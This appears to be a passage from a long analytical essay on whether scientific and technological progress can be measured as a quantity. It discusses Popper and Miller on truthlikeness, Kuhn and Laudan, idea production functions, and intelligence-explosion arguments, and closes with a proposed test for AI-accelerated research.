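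This is a dominance rule, so it would need no weights but leave many pairs of theories unranked. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that it never ranks one false theory above another. Oddie (1986) notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly narrower result in 1970 but did not publish it.

*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two steps. Suppose A and B are both false, and let f be any false consequence of A.

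1. Suppose A has a true consequence, t, that B lacks. Then "t and f" also follows from A, and it is false because f is false. It doesn't follow from B, because t would then follow from B too. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. Suppose B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks. The statement "either f is false or g is true" is true, because f is false. It follows from B, because g does. It doesn't follow from A, because A implies f, and together they would imply g. So B also has a true consequence that A lacks.

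In either case, A fails one of Popper's first two conditions. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory 1 says it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory 2 says it is cold, dry and still. Theory 1 has a true consequence that theory 2 lacks, "it is rainy", but it also has a false consequence that theory 2 lacks, "it is cold and rainy". Popper's definition therefore can't rank the two, although theory 1 is right about two of the three features of the weather and theory 2 is right about none.

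Comparing only the true consequences of theories, as Popper was tempted to do, would let anyone improve a false theory by adding nonsense to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that, by this measure, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". The longer claim implies the true statement that either there are eight planets or they are all made of green cheese, and the shorter one doesn't. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), some philosophers have tried to save the approach by comparing only the theories' axioms, or only their simpler consequences.

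### Counting errors

Tichý suggested counting a theory's mistakes instead. Theory 1 makes one mistake about the weather and theory 2 makes three, so theory 1 is closer to the truth. If all mistakes are equally serious, we can also use the count to measure how much closer it is.

Counting is harder when a theory leaves something open. "Cold and dry" covers two possibilities, one windy with two errors and one still with three. Averaging them gives 2.5 errors, which is better than the three in "cold, dry and still". Niiniluoto instead combines two quantities:

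closeness to the truth = 1 − aM − bS

- M is the number of errors in the most accurate possibility that the theory leaves open, divided by the maximum of three.
- S is the total number of errors in all the possibilities it leaves open, divided by the total for all eight kinds of weather, which is 12.
- The weight a reflects how much someone cares about getting close to the truth, and b how much they care about ruling out possibilities that are far from it.

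| Theory | M | S | Closeness if a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 | Closeness if a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and dry | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Cold, dry and still | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| No opinion | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The weights determine which of the two theories counts as closer to the truth, and whether either is better than having no opinion. Niiniluoto finds that making a twice as large as b, as in the first set of weights, gives intuitively reasonable results in many applications. But no fact about the weather requires that ratio, and the makers of a composite index also have to choose weights that the facts don't settle.

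Scientists also have to compare theories without knowing the truth. They can estimate each theory's error by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. An astronomer who is 80% sure that there are eight planets and 20% sure that there are nine should expect "nine" to be wrong by 0.8 planets on average, and "twelve" by 3.8. Later evidence could reverse such a comparison, so Niiniluoto calls it estimated progress, as distinct from real progress.

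Learning a truth doesn't always bring someone closer to the whole truth. Suppose an astronomer wrongly believes that there are either nine or 20 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are either eight or 20. The astronomer would conclude that there are 20, which is much further from the true number, eight, than nine is. The value of a discovery can therefore depend on what people believed before they made it.

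### Miller's reversal

Miller's most influential objection is that the number of errors in a theory depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Someone could describe the weather by whether it is hot, whether it is "Minnesotan" and whether it is "Arizonan". A day is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither.

| | Truth | Theory 1 (cold, rainy, windy) | Theory 2 (cold, dry, still) |
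|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Yes | No | No |
| Rainy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windy | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Errors about hot, rainy and windy** | | **1** | **3** |
| Minnesotan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arizonan | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Errors about hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan** | | **3** | **1** |

The new vocabulary loses no information, because anyone who knows whether a day is hot and whether it is Minnesotan can work out whether it is rainy. It isn't logically more complicated either, because someone who grew up with it could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". If the two vocabularies are equally legitimate, closeness to the truth isn't even an ordinal scale, because translating the theories from one vocabulary to the other reverses their order.

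Miller's *The accuracy of predictions* (1975) extended the objection to numerical predictions. Suppose the temperature is 10°C in the morning and 20°C in the afternoon. Forecast A gives 11°C and 19°C, so it is off by one degree each time, while forecast B gives 12°C and 22°C and is off by two. The same day can also be described by how much the temperature rose and what it would reach if it rose by the same amount again.

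| | Truth | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Afternoon | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Rise | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| After a second equal rise | 30 | 27 | 32 |

Forecast B is now closer on both quantities, with errors of zero and two degrees, compared with two and three degrees for forecast A. The last two rows contain the same information as the first two.

*Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) proposes to solve this by accounting for errors and uncertainties in observations and predictions. Errors in the last two rows are related, because a mistake about the afternoon affects both, and a measure of accuracy can allow for this. If morning and afternoon errors are typically the same size and unrelated to each other, forecast A is more accurate in either description. If they usually go in the same direction, with a correlation above 0.6, forecast B is more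 accurate in both. The ranking then depends on facts about forecasting errors instead of vocabulary. This works well for numerical predictions, but it is harder to apply to theories about what exists, where nobody knows how errors are distributed.

Another reply is that some vocabularies describe the world better than others. Rain wets the ground on any day, but two Minnesotan days may have nothing in common, because one could be hot and rainy and the other cold and dry. The philosopher David Armstrong argued that developed science can discover which properties are genuine. This is a good reason to prefer "rainy" to "Minnesotan". But scientists at the frontier often don't know which properties are fundamental, and physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either position or momentum as a basic concept.

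Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not express the same claims. If he is right, no claim has two different degrees of closeness to the truth. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthlikeness points out the uncomfortable result that two groups of researchers could respond to the same evidence with corresponding theories, and one group would be close to the truth in its own terms while the other was far from it in theirs.

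A more modest reply is that how close a theory is to the truth depends on the question people want to answer. Most people want to know whether it will rain. But a farmer whose crop dries out in heat without rain, and rots in rain without heat, mainly needs to know whether the day will be Minnesotan, meaning either hot and rainy or neither. Niiniluoto's measure allows for this by making the distance between two answers depend on the question. This reply doesn't provide a single ranking of theories for all purposes, but people who share a question can still agree on which answer is closer to the truth.

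### Counting solved problems

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought that science progresses by solving problems, and that this doesn't require getting closer to the truth. In 1977, Larry Laudan turned the idea into something like a formula, in which a theory's effectiveness is the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. For Laudan, an anomaly is a problem that the theory doesn't solve but a rival does.

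If scientists can use a new theory to solve every problem they could solve with the old one, and some others, without creating new difficulties, the new theory is better however the problems are weighted. In other cases they have to count problems, and it isn't clear what qualifies as one problem. Niiniluoto points out that calculating the orbit of Mars with Newton's mechanics could be one problem, but the same calculation answers infinitely many questions about where Mars will be at a given moment.

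Suppose theory X explains the orbit of Mars but not the tides or the paths of comets, and theory Y explains the tides and the comets but not Mars. If each of the three counts as one problem and all are equally important, X scores 1 − 2 = −1 and Y scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the position of Mars on each night of the year counts as a separate problem, X scores 365 − 2 = 363 and Y scores 2 − 365 = −363. Laudan could avoid this reversal by giving each night 1/365 of the importance of the whole orbit, but he would still need to compare the importance of the orbit with that of the tides.

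A theory's score can also fall when someone invents a better rival, because what counts as an anomaly for a theory depends on its rivals. The theory is still as useful as before, so its low score may reflect progress elsewhere.

Alexander Bird objects that the problem-solving account counts false solutions as progress. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If someone had derived an explanation of this supposed effect from a false theory, the problem would count as solved. Defenders can require solutions to be true, but then their account depends on truth, a dependence Kuhn and Laudan wanted to avoid.

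### Accumulating knowledge or understanding

Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Knowledge has to be true and properly justified, so a lucky correct guess doesn't count. On this account, scientists clearly make progress when they keep everything they knew and learn something more, but there is no obvious way to measure how much more. Bird counts cataloguing stars as progress, but nobody would conclude that a catalogue of a million stars, which contains a million facts, contributes a million times as much as the discovery of one law of physics.

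The account also has trouble explaining progress from one false theory to another, as from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's and then Kepler's. Bird replies that if a false theory is approximately true, scientists can know this and improve the approximation. But according to Juha Saatsi, nobody could assess how close Newton's mechanics was to the truth until Einstein's general theory of relativity, so Newton couldn't have known that it was approximately true. Niiniluoto adds that astronomers rejected Ptolemy's theory that the planets and the sun orbit the earth, and didn't keep it as an approximation.

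Finnur Dellsén argued in 2016 that scientific progress is an increase in understanding, which means grasping how to explain and predict things correctly. On his account, scientists can understand something better before they have enough evidence to know it. His example is Einstein, who explained Brownian motion, the random jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, as the effect of moving molecules. Conversely, recording a meaningless statistical correlation adds to knowledge but not to understanding.

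In a later version, Dellsén requires a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive grasp of how things depend on one another, for example as cause and effect. A model that is both more accurate and more comprehensive than another is therefore better. But suppose one model predicts the tides in a single harbour to within a centimetre, and another predicts them in every harbour to within 20 centimetres. Ranking them requires deciding how much accuracy is worth giving up for wider coverage. Bird also objects that the discovery of X-rays in 1895 was progress even though it revealed no such dependencies.

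### Kuhn's incommensurability

A further difficulty is that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, as Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend separately argued in 1962. The term comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. *Incommensurability* (Sankey, 2006) describes the supposed relation between theories as incomparability or limited comparability, and much of the debate has been about which of these follows.

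According to Kuhn, a revolution can change the problems that scientists expect a theory to solve. Newton's theory included an attraction between bodies but didn't explain it. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes thought any theory of mechanics had to explain such a force, so many initially rejected Newton's. After his theory was accepted, physicists dismissed the question as illegitimate, until general relativity offered an answer. Philosophers use the term "Kuhn loss" for a problem that an old theory solved and its replacement doesn't. Because of such losses, a new theory can solve far more problems than the old one without solving all the problems the old one did.

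A revolution can also change what words refer to. In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun was a planet and the earth wasn't, and Copernicus reversed this. The two theories therefore can't be compared by counting correct statements about "planets", because the word refers to different things in each. Kuhn concluded that there is "no shared metric" for showing that later theories are closer to the truth.

Even scientists who understand both theories may reasonably disagree about which is better. Kuhn thought scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth, but apply and weigh them differently. Einstein had made a similar point in 1949, when he wrote that choosing between theories involves a "reciprocal weighing of incommensurable qualities".

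Kuhn repeatedly said that incommensurable theories can still be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of astronomers who calculate where a planet should appear in the sky, first with the earth at the centre and then with the sun. They can check both predictions against the same observation and measure the errors in degrees, even if the theories disagree about what a planet is. Feyerabend thought that differences in meaning affected every prediction, but he too accepted that experiments could favour one theory over another.

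Comparisons of predictive accuracy are often decisive, but they measure only one thing that scientists want from a theory. Two theories can predict the same planetary positions while disagreeing about whether the earth moves. If one theory predicts Mars's position better and another predicts Mercury's better, ranking them by overall accuracy also requires deciding how much weight to give each planet.

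Niiniluoto replies to Kuhn that scientists can often treat rival theories as answers to the same question, after translating them into common terms if necessary. For example, physicists have held very different theories of the electron while talking about the same particles. This reply is convincing for electrons and planetary positions, but less so when a revolution has changed the question.

### Adding up progress across science

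Niiniluoto also accepts that two theories can be compared for closeness to the truth only if they answer the same questions. Newton's theory can be compared with Einstein's in this way, but not with Darwin's.

Scoring the answers to each question numerically wouldn't be enough to compare progress across questions. Suppose physicists raise the closeness of their best answer to one question from 0.5 to 0.7, and biologists raise theirs to another from 0.5 to 0.6. The physicists haven't necessarily made twice as much progress. On Niiniluoto's measure, the true answer to every question scores 1, however important or difficult the question is, so a gain of 0.1 on one question needn't represent as much progress as the same gain on another. Scientists who rank discoveries within their own field in a survey avoid this problem, but their rankings don't provide a way to compare progress between fields.

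Even if scientists share the same aims, those aims don't provide the weights. A shared commitment to accuracy and simplicity doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other, or how much a better theory of earthquakes is worth compared with a better theory of inheritance. Philosophers also disagree about whether science has objective aims. Darrell Rowbottom argues that it doesn't, and that standards of good science are ultimately subjective. Niiniluoto replies, perhaps rightly, that science is a social institution whose members are jointly committed to certain methods and values.

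Showing that science has progressed is much easier than showing how much. If scientists have better answers to some questions than they had in 1900 and worse answers to none, science has progressed however we weight the questions, as long as every weight is positive. Kuhn argued that new theories sometimes lose explanations that older ones provided, so some answers may have become worse. But a few losses among thousands of gains would reverse the conclusion only if those losses had enormous weight. By contrast, to show that science progressed twice as fast in the 1920s as in the 1980s, we would have to add up gains on different questions, and reasonable changes to the weights could easily alter the result.

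## Can technological progress be a quantity with causes and effects?

Economists often claim that more researchers cause faster technological progress, and that existing technology makes new discoveries easier or harder. Some forecasters expect an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster. Both groups treat technological progress as a quantity with causes and effects. This requires a scale, and it also requires the total to have regular causes and effects regardless of which inventions make it up.

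### The idea production function

In 1995 Charles Jones replaced Romer's assumption about research with a more flexible equation, now known as an idea production function:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

- R is the number of researchers.
- A is the stock of existing ideas, which economists usually represent by total factor productivity (TFP).
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people do research at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they find only 1.41 times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
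- φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas help, as when a microscope leads to discoveries in biology. If it is negative, they hinder, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

Romer's version sets both λ and φ to 1. If φ is 0.5 instead, quadrupling the stock of ideas only doubles the number of new ideas the same researchers find each year, so the stock's percentage growth rate halves.

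Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1 − φ)g. Long-run growth is therefore:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

If λ is 0.75, φ is −0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 1.5, or 2% a year.

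This formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself. If a government doubles the number of researchers once, and the number then goes back to growing by 4% a year, technological growth jumps from 2% to about 3.4%, then drifts back to 2% as ideas get harder to find. Technology ends up about 41% more advanced than it would have been without the doubling.

The result changes if machines do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). With λ at 0.75, there are three possibilities:

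| φ | What happens to the growth rate | Time for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls | 19% longer than the last |
| 0.25 | Stays constant | The same as the last |
| 0.5 | Rises | 16% shorter than the last |

In the last case, if the first doubling took a year, there would be infinitely many doublings within 6.3 years according to the equation. Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so the equation would have to fail at some point, though possibly only after enormous progress.

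The outcome here depends on whether λ / (1 − φ) is greater than 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this ratio the returns to research effort. In an economy they describe that uses its output to buy research machines, growth accelerates without limit if the returns to research plus the returns to capital exceed 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the United States imply returns to research of about 0.32. With the usual capital share of one third, the total is 0.65, so growth would slow.

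The total could exceed 1 if machines could also replace most workers, because output would then rise more nearly in proportion to the number of machines. Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* reports that Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth "hard to avoid" for this reason, since returns to capital of 0.68 would be enough to produce it. It objects that their result depends on "a few mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of knowledge fully offsets the diminishing returns to adding machines.

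### How much the estimates vary

The long-run formula suggests a simple estimate of the returns to research, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research. Erdil and colleagues compare this method with statistical models that allow for random variation and periods of unsteady growth.

| Field | Dividing the growth rates | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 |
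| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Solving logic puzzles | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. In most of these fields, the data can't show whether the returns are above or below 1. The last four estimates each use a single figure for average progress over several years and measure research by the number of people who published papers on the subject, so their ranges may be too narrow.

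The best data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues measured the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish by how much less computing it needed to play equally well, and measured research by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. But this ratio is a reliable estimate only if both have been growing steadily for a long time or if λ is large, and in chess λ was only about 0.39. A more careful estimate of 0.83 is more credible, but too imprecise to rule out a value above 1. If AI systems took over the work on Stockfish, a value above 1 would imply that progress accelerates, and a value below 1 that it slows down.

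The American figures agree better, but they provide little evidence that researchers cause growth. Research effort and TFP both rose fairly smoothly from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are worth about as much as three independent observations for separating λ from φ. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. Research could still affect growth, since two steadily rising series would look much the same whether or not one caused the other. Economists need other evidence for the causal claim, such as studies of what happens after a sudden change in research funding.

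More people join a field when it looks promising, so the field may then advance because it was promising rather than because they joined. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changes the amount of research on chess programs without otherwise affecting progress, but didn't find a suitable example.

### Does "more technology" have a definite effect?

Even perfect data wouldn't help if the total had no definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with an invented example about two kinds of cholesterol. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but researchers who are unaware of the difference measure only total cholesterol.

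| LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Raising someone's total cholesterol from low to medium could cut their risk to 10% or double it to 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol rises. In the population that Spirtes and Scheines describe, people with a medium total have an average risk of 61%, but neither change would produce that risk. A clinical trial might not reveal the problem. If every patient took the same drug, the trial would show one clear effect, even though a different drug that produced the same total could have the opposite effect.

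"More technology" may be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose one country raises its TFP by 5% through better computers and another through better fertilizer. Both can produce 5% more with the same labour and capital, but the first has probably also made its researchers more productive. The idea production function can't represent this difference, because φ applies to the total stock of ideas, whatever they are.

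However, an aggregate of different things can still have a definite effect. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the risks so that both ways of reaching a medium total lead to a 30% risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, even though it still combines two kinds of cholesterol. It has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL, so an aggregate can be a proper cause of one outcome and not of another.

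Researchers can test for this by checking whether knowing a total's components improves predictions made from the total alone. For technology, they could compare industries or countries with similar productivity and see whether those with more advanced computing later make discoveries faster. If they do, even after allowing for differences in research effort, φ describes a typical mixture of past inventions and could change when the mixture does.

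GDP is the best-known example of a crude aggregate that economists successfully treat as having causes and effects. It combines goods and services as different as tanks and haircuts, yet when it falls sharply, unemployment usually rises and tax revenue drops, whichever industries shrink. Many of these effects depend on income, and people spend a dollar in much the same way wherever they earned it. GDP is a poor guide to outcomes that depend on what an economy produces, such as pollution.

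By this standard, a rise in TFP should have a fairly definite effect on income, though this is partly true by definition because economists calculate TFP from output. Its effect on further discovery is much less certain, because ideas aren't interchangeable the way dollars are. A chemist can't use an improvement in retailing to analyse a molecule.

### Popper and the prediction of knowledge

Karl Popper argued that we can't scientifically predict the growth of knowledge, because we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Since the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, he concluded that we can't predict the course of history either. McDonough (2021) sets out this argument in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* and illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation and couldn't have known what later generations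 would learn about farming.

Predicting the amount of progress doesn't require predicting its content. A life insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, chipmakers planned around Moore's law for decades without knowing how they would make each generation of chips. Popper's argument shows that nobody can describe a future discovery in full without making it, but someone could still predict roughly how many discoveries a thousand chemists will make.

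His distinction between laws and trends is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for Popper, a trend describes what has happened in a particular case and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. A scientific law supports conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repetitive.

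The idea production function has the conditional form that Popper wanted, since economists can use it to predict how the rate of discovery will change if the number of researchers changes. But they estimate λ and φ from past trends, and these numbers may change when the methods of research do. An insurer that relies on past claims has the same problem if a new disease appears.

Stockfish underwent such a change in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions and its measured efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to the first 80% of the data and predicting the rest, and they chose that cut-off so that the first part included the jump. A jump that large would have been extremely unlikely under a model fitted only to the earlier years.

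McDonough notes that Popper accepted some social predictions, including economists' predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A forecast that doubling the number of chemists will produce 50% more discoveries next year, if they use known methods, is compatible with this. A forecast of when machines will transform all of science is much closer to what he called prophecy. It is also open to one of Popper's criticisms of Marx. Employers could read Marx and make concessions that prevented a revolution, and governments and investors can likewise read a forecast about AI and act in ways that make it wrong.

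### Inventions in a particular order

Historians may object that progress is a sequence of particular inventions, not a quantity, and that each invention's effects depend on what came before. An LED lamp would have been almost useless before anyone could generate electricity. Bloom and colleagues met this difficulty when they considered the price of light as a case study. They explained, in a passage Erdil and colleagues quote, that generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and that they didn't know how to count all the relevant research.

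In *Scientific stagnation*, the writer Gwern gives an example in which the same total progress could have very different consequences depending on which of two advances comes first. If computer hardware improves much faster than AI software, the first barely adequate AI program will immediately have vast computing power available. If software improves first, rivals may race to assemble enough computers to run it.

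Totals can be regular even when each event is unique. Every traffic accident has its own history, yet accidents become more frequent on icy roads. Totals are regular when they include many separate events of similar size. If the contributions of different inventions are independent, and their standard deviation equals their average, then the total from 100 inventions has a standard deviation of 10% of its expected value, compared with 50% for the total from four.

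Progress is easier to treat as a quantity when it comes from thousands of small improvements than when a few breakthroughs dominate. Gwern describes each technology's progress as an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Many overlapping S-curves can add up to a smooth trend, but the trend lasts only as long as new curves keep starting. Economists who treat φ as constant in growth models are assuming that new curves will keep starting.

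### When intelligence isn't the bottleneck

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that greater intelligence produces faster progress. Kelly dismisses this as "thinkism". In his view, no amount of thought about the existing literature could explain how cells age, because biologists don't have enough data. Gathering more is slow, since many experiments on living things take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can help choose promising experiments, but they leave things out, so someone has to check them against the real world.

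This is a good argument against instant progress, but it doesn't show how much faster science could become. A more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, or think of one that gives an answer sooner. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) offers a way to calculate this effect in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He takes his question from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who asked how much being smarter helps with a given task.

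Jones divides research into many tasks, such as designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. A parameter, θ (theta), describes how much weak performance on one task limits the overall result. At θ = 1, strength in one task fully compensates for weakness in another. Jones considers θ = −1 typical of research, which means the slowest and most expensive tasks matter most.

If θ is −1 and a laboratory divides its budget optimally, the cost of a unit of progress is the square of the average of the square roots of the task costs. Suppose a third of spending goes on tasks that machines already do, and two thirds on tasks that people do. The two groups of tasks contribute to that average in the same proportions. If the machines became infinitely productive, their third would disappear and the cost of progress would fall to the square of two thirds, or 4/9, of its former level. Each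 dollar would then buy 2.25 times as much progress. If the machines became ten times as productive, each dollar would buy only about 1.7 times as much.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum increase in progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These limits assume that all the machines become infinitely productive, including microscopes and colliders. If AI does only half of the existing machine tasks and takes over none from people, the first figure falls to 1.44. So taking over more of the work usually matters more than doing a few tasks extremely well. Jones gives the example of statistics in economics. Inverting one large table of numbers by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

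The main weakness of the calculation is the value of θ. Jones relies on an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1. But that study compared human teams with different members. A machine might find ways around a bottleneck that no combination of people could, for example by replacing a slow experiment with several quick ones. The bottleneck would then be a result of current research methods, and θ could change.

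His model does avoid one problem with the idea production function. It doesn't need a single total for technology, because researchers can choose the outcome, such as the structure of a protein or average life expectancy. Combining fields brings the problem back. If fields that advance slowly hold back the whole economy, as he expects, even very fast progress in software might not raise overall growth much.

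### Does intelligence produce more intelligence?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the other half of the causal claim, that intelligence is a single thing a machine could increase. In his 2011 post *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagines someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness" and builds a machine that makes everything better, including itself. This sounds absurd because "better" is a label for countless separate improvements, and Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar label for mental abilities. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among the main pieces in Hanson's long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

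The comparison is a useful warning, but mental abilities might have more in common than different kinds of improvement do. Faster computers can help a machine with almost every mental task, but there is no similar resource that would improve both a sandwich and a tax law.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that we can ask how fast intelligence grows, but argues that forecasts of an explosion depend on growth assumptions that lack enough support. He criticizes Nick Bostrom, among others, who treats the rate of improvement in a machine's intelligence as the effort put into it divided by how hard it is to improve. Suppose people put in constant effort and intelligence doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds more intelligence than the last for the same effort, so difficulty must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the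 machine then takes over the work, effort also rises in proportion to its intelligence, and the rate of improvement becomes proportional to intelligence squared. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so if the first took 18 months, infinitely many would fit into three years.

According to *Summary*, a forum post on his paper, Thorstad replies that the 18-month figure is inconsistent with the record. Hardware improvements have brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence, so difficulty has been rising.

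This is a strong objection to Bostrom's figure, since doubling computing power doesn't double intelligence. But whether the gains are getting smaller depends on the scale. In Erdil and colleagues' formula for Stockfish, doubling the computing power adds about 99 points to the program's chess rating, so exponential growth in computing produces only steady growth in the rating. But if we ignore draws, each 99-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so the odds grow exponentially. Neither scale is the correct measure of chess intelligence, so "diminishing returns to intelligence" is as hard to interpret as "doubling intelligence".

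David Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* makes the argument without a general measure of intelligence. He needs only some mental capacity, G, such that a system with more of it is correspondingly better at creating systems with still more. If G also correlates with other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning, those abilities will rise with it.

This avoids ranking all minds on one scale, but the argument still requires G to cause better design, so a statistical index wouldn't be enough. The size of each step also matters. If every generation of machines has 10% more G than the last, the fiftieth has over 100 times as much as the first designers. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, G never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers's definition rules out the second case, so the open question is whether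 any capacity fits it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its own ability to think. He argues that we can reason about these returns before anyone has a precise unit for them, and he looks for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection would have stopped enlarging our ancestors' brains if the extra tissue hadn't justified the energy it used. The returns to better brains therefore can't have collapsed over that range.

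This is reasonable evidence against a ceiling just above the level of chimpanzees. It is weaker evidence about the returns to research on AI, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and our ancestors weren't redesigning their own brains. Still, it shows that qualitative evidence can support or weaken a claim about returns, much as people could learn about heat before they had reliable thermometers.

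### Testing for a twofold acceleration

In its 2026 test for a sustained twofold acceleration of its own research, Anthropic treats the rate of progress as a quantity that AI can increase. Whether the company can test for that effect depends on what it compares.

A company that compares this year's improvement in its models with last year's needs an interval scale, as Epoch AI's claim about faster progress did. Comparing two teams working in parallel requires only a clock and agreement on what counts as reaching a chosen level of performance. Suppose two similar teams start from the same model, and only one has AI tools. If that team reaches the level in six months and the other takes a year, it was twice as fast, whatever numbers anyone assigns to the levels. The result can still depend on what the company chooses to measure. In Demirer and colleagues' study, programmers' saved changes to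 code rose far more than their releases.

Showing that AI caused the acceleration also requires a fair comparison. A company that adopts AI tools may hire more people and buy more computers in the same year. Assigning the tools to some projects at random would help separate these causes, although ideas would spread between teams and make the tools' effect look smaller than it is.

The amount of AI help needed to double the rate of progress depends heavily on the model. In the idea production function, doubling the rate takes twice as much effective research if λ is 1, and almost six times as much if λ is 0.39, the estimate for chess. In Benjamin Jones's model with θ at −1, AI could double progress per dollar by doing, at no cost, the tasks that now take up 29% of research spending. If no task can compensate for another, AI would have to take over tasks that make up 50% of spending.

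If φ is less than 1, keeping progress at twice its old rate requires effective research to keep growing twice as fast as before. Giving every researcher an assistant that doubles their output is like doubling the number of researchers once, so progress speeds up and then gradually returns to its old rate. A company that sees a burst of progress over a few months therefore can't yet tell whether its effective research has jumped once or will keep growing faster.

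The company could make a testable causal claim by estimating λ and φ from its earlier work, publishing a forecast that depends on how much staff, computing and AI help it will have, and checking the forecast a year later. It could also compare teams that doubled their rate of progress by hiring people with teams that doubled it by using AI. If both groups then improved equally fast with the same resources, that would be evidence that the rate matters and not how the teams achieved it. If only one group kept improving, the forecast would need to include the kind of research the teams did as well as its rate.
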